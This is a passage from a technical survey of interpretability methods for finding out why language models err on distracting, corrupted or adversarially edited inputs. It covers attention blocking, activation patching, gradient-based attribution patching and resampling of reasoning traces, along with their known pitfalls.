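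In an attack study, one can block the answer position's attention to the altered word. If the original answer returns, that connection was necessary for the error. If it does not, the word may still be responsible, because information can reach the answer position through other tokens. *Back to the Question* (2026) reports such a case in models that process images. Over 90% of the attention from the answer position went to text, yet irrelevant images still led to wrong answers. Cutting the connection between those images and the text tokens corrected wrong answers. A map of attention from the answer position would not have shown this indirect route.

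The effect in that study depended on which layers the researchers blocked, and the best layers to block may differ between models. Geva and colleagues found that early feedforward networks in GPT-2 supplied most of the information about a subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more in models based on Qwen.

### Results for distracting and corrupted text

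Kukreja and colleagues placed irrelevant text before prompts that five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could otherwise complete. The prompts tested factual recall or required the model to keep track of people's names. The irrelevant text was either a sentence of about 12 tokens or a paragraph of about 100. In one example, adding a sentence about computers before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3.

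They tried two interventions on the middle layers' attention heads at the last position. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text restored between 41% and 90% of the lost logit. Blocking the same heads' attention to the irrelevant text raised the logit by 0.17 at most. So much of the drop passed through these heads, but their direct attention to the irrelevant text accounted for little of it. Blocking also returns attention to the rest of the prompt, so the drop probably came mostly from the vectors the heads received from earlier layers. Copying only the attention weights from the run without the irrelevant text would test this directly.

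A high restored fraction in the first intervention should be interpreted carefully, because the heads' outputs carry the effect of added text whether it helps or harms. When the added sentence stated the correct answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of its benefit.

Kukreja and colleagues then selected about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, that attended to the irrelevant text and supported the correct answer less when that text was present. Most of the lost support came from weaker contributions from the question itself. Blocking these heads' attention to the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four further tasks.

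This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise of only 0.17 in the earlier test, because the heads, tasks and measures were different. Accuracy also depends on the scores of competing words. The selected heads raised the scores of words related to the distraction, so blocking those heads could let the correct answer score highest even if its own logit hardly changed.

Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position with its clean version gave the best recovery, 97.6%. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the closer a copied vector is to the output, the more the patch amounts to pasting in the clean answer.

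Attention controls the answer in some settings. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) tested a model on prompts with one relevant document and 19 irrelevant ones. Increasing the attention of 20 selected heads to the relevant document raised the share of exactly correct answers to as much as 0.916. Decreasing it lowered the share to 0.320, close to the 0.276 that the model scored without the relevant document. The same change in other heads had a limited effect, and too large an increase across 600 heads made the model perform worse than it did with no intervention. These results leave open whether the irrelevant documents caused errors by drawing attention away from the relevant one. Testing that would require raising the heads' attention to the relevant document only to the level it had without the irrelevant ones.

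Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied words that were misspelled or replaced, which is closer to a word-swapping attack, although no attacker chose the changes. They patched clean vectors into the damaged run one position at a time. In the first layer of a small model trained on number sequences, patching a damaged position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and in late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the position that produces the answer. Language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same progression.

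A single attack can therefore look like a problem with the altered word in one layer and with the answer position in another. Garg and Beck also averaged the absolute size of each effect, which shows where a patch had influence but not whether it helped. The restored fraction keeps the sign, so it shows whether the patch helped.

A model may make an error without any change in how it processes the question. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) patched Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and found that the same components processed the question with and without irrelevant text.

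### How well gradients predict a patch

Patching every component separately is expensive. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion individual neuron values in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. For a component with the value $n$, the estimate is

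$$\hat{I} = \big(n_{\text{noise}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the target score and the gradient comes from the clean run. This is the first-order approximation behind gradient-weighted attention, applied to a replacement instead of a removal. It isn't the same as subtracting two gradient-weighted heatmaps, because each heatmap uses the gradient from its own run. To estimate what the attention shift did, one multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient from a single run.

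Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other shortcuts they tried, but it missed some of them badly.

Many of the misses involved queries and keys in heads with saturated attention. Suppose a head compares one token with all the others, and the token's score is 6 points above theirs combined, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. The slope at that point is about 0.0025. If an attack lowers the score by 8 points, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12. This is a serious problem for attack studies because the gradient can greatly underestimate the largest attention shifts.

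The correction is to run the softmax on the changed queries or keys to get the exact new attention weights, then use the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

The estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component may raise the target score directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the indirect effect is estimated as −1.00, the estimated total is zero and the component drops off the list. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. AtP\*, the method with both corrections, missed fewer important components.

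They tested how well the method ranks components but not how accurately it estimates sizes, so its scores cannot replace a restored fraction. They recommend using it to shortlist components and then actually patching the top ones. They are also less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the approximation is more likely to fail.

Garg and Beck's results suggest extra caution with successful attacks. They moved the model's internal vector step by step from its clean value to its damaged one and compared the actual change in the logit with the change the gradient predicted. The prediction was close for small steps, but for the full step its error was roughly four to eight times as large on texts where the model failed as on texts where it still answered correctly. If adversarial edits behave the same way, gradients will be least accurate for successful attacks,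 which are the ones figures usually show.

### Models that write out their reasoning

When a model writes hundreds of sentences before answering, an attack may work by changing an early sentence that shapes the rest. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the sentences that matter. The study used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each.

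The first method was resampling. They cut the solution off just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. The second method measured how much attention each sentence received from later ones in "receiver heads", which are attention heads that focus on a few sentences. The third suppressed attention to a sentence in every layer and head and measured the change in the model's predictions for later sentences.

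One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first settled on 20, but its thirteenth sentence (counting from zero) proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in expected accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would have missed the rise, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

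Across all the solutions, the three methods agreed only weakly:

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. They call the correlation between attention and resampling weak to moderate but consistent, because it was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. A correlation of 0.22 is too weak to infer a sentence's effect from the attention it received.

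They also removed heads and tested the model on a separate set of problems. The intact model solved 64.1%. Without the top 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920, it solved 27.7%, significantly less than the 37.3% it solved when other heads were removed from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Receiver heads therefore seem more important than average, but without the comparison with other heads, the entire fall from 64.1% to 27.7% would look like an effect specific to receiver heads.

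Resampling suits the study of attacks because it needs no access to the model's internals. In the table-reordering study, for example, one could give Llama the reordered table and the first sentence of its correct answer, then sample the rest many times. If Llama usually reached the correct answer again, the attack would have worked largely by changing how the answer began.

### Objections to patching and knockout

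A patched run combines quantities that may never occur together, such as clean attention weights and attacked value vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached attention weights also applies here. *Stochastic Chameleons* goes further, damaging words by adding random noise with three times the normal spread of the embeddings. Kadem and Zheng warn that a model may fail after an intervention because its internal state is unusual, not because the removed head was important. They note that replacing a head's output with its average, instead of zero, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

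Copying attention from a real run avoids values that the model never produces, but it can still create unusual combinations. A patch from a harmless edit creates a similar mismatch, so it can serve as a control. If it does as much damage as the attacked attention, the mismatch may be responsible. A patch that restores the correct answer is stronger evidence than one that breaks it, because a strange internal state can easily break an answer but is unlikely to restore the correct one across many texts. As another check, Bogdan and colleagues compared attention suppression with resampling, which leaves the model's internals alone.

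Other heads can also compensate for an intervention. Garg and Beck cite 2023 work on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers partly make up for a removed one. In their own small model, removing all eight heads from a single layer left accuracy close to normal when averaged across layers. A connection can therefore look unimportant because other components compensated for its loss. To measure its direct contribution, researchers can hold the later components at their original values or patch several heads together. To find out whether the answer would have changed, they should include compensation in the result, because it is part of how the model works.

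The order of patching matters when components interact. In the earlier case where either of two heads is enough, the first head restored accounts for the whole effect, and the second adds nothing. When patched separately, each head restores 100%, so the fractions add up to 200%. One remedy is to try several orders and report the range, along with the result for the whole group.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) raises a related objection. It studies models given contradictory worked examples, where some early heads register the conflict and later heads resolve it. Patching the early heads with clean values removes the conflict, so the answer improves even if the fault lay in how the later heads resolved it. The paper calls such results false positives and instead measures what each head adds directly to the output.

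The objection is right about locating the fault, but the early patch still shows that the answer depended on those heads. Measuring direct contributions also has a limit. Kramár and colleagues point out that it misses components that act only through others, as an attention shift in an early layer often would.

Texts of different lengths don't have matching positions, so Garg and Beck patched only texts with replaced or misspelled words and left out those with deleted words or added sentences. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes adding padding tokens to make two inputs equally long, but padding can itself change the attention. Kukreja and colleagues avoided the problem by copying head outputs only at the last position, which exists in both texts. If the attack inserts a phrase, another option is to block attention to it. These last two methods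 test something narrower than the effect of the whole attention pattern.

Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's attention weights, so they can't test claims about its attention. They can still test which parts of the input matter. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, do this for models that describe images, using only the probabilities of the output tokens. They look for image regions that are enough to produce the chosen words and whose removal makes those words unlikely. The equivalent for an attacked text is to restore the original words, one at a time or in groups, and record when the original answer returns. With services that don't provide token probabilities, one has to sample many answers and count them.

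Researchers can also run the full patching procedure on an open model that the same attack fools. The results describe only the open model, because the closed model may fail on the same text for a different reason.
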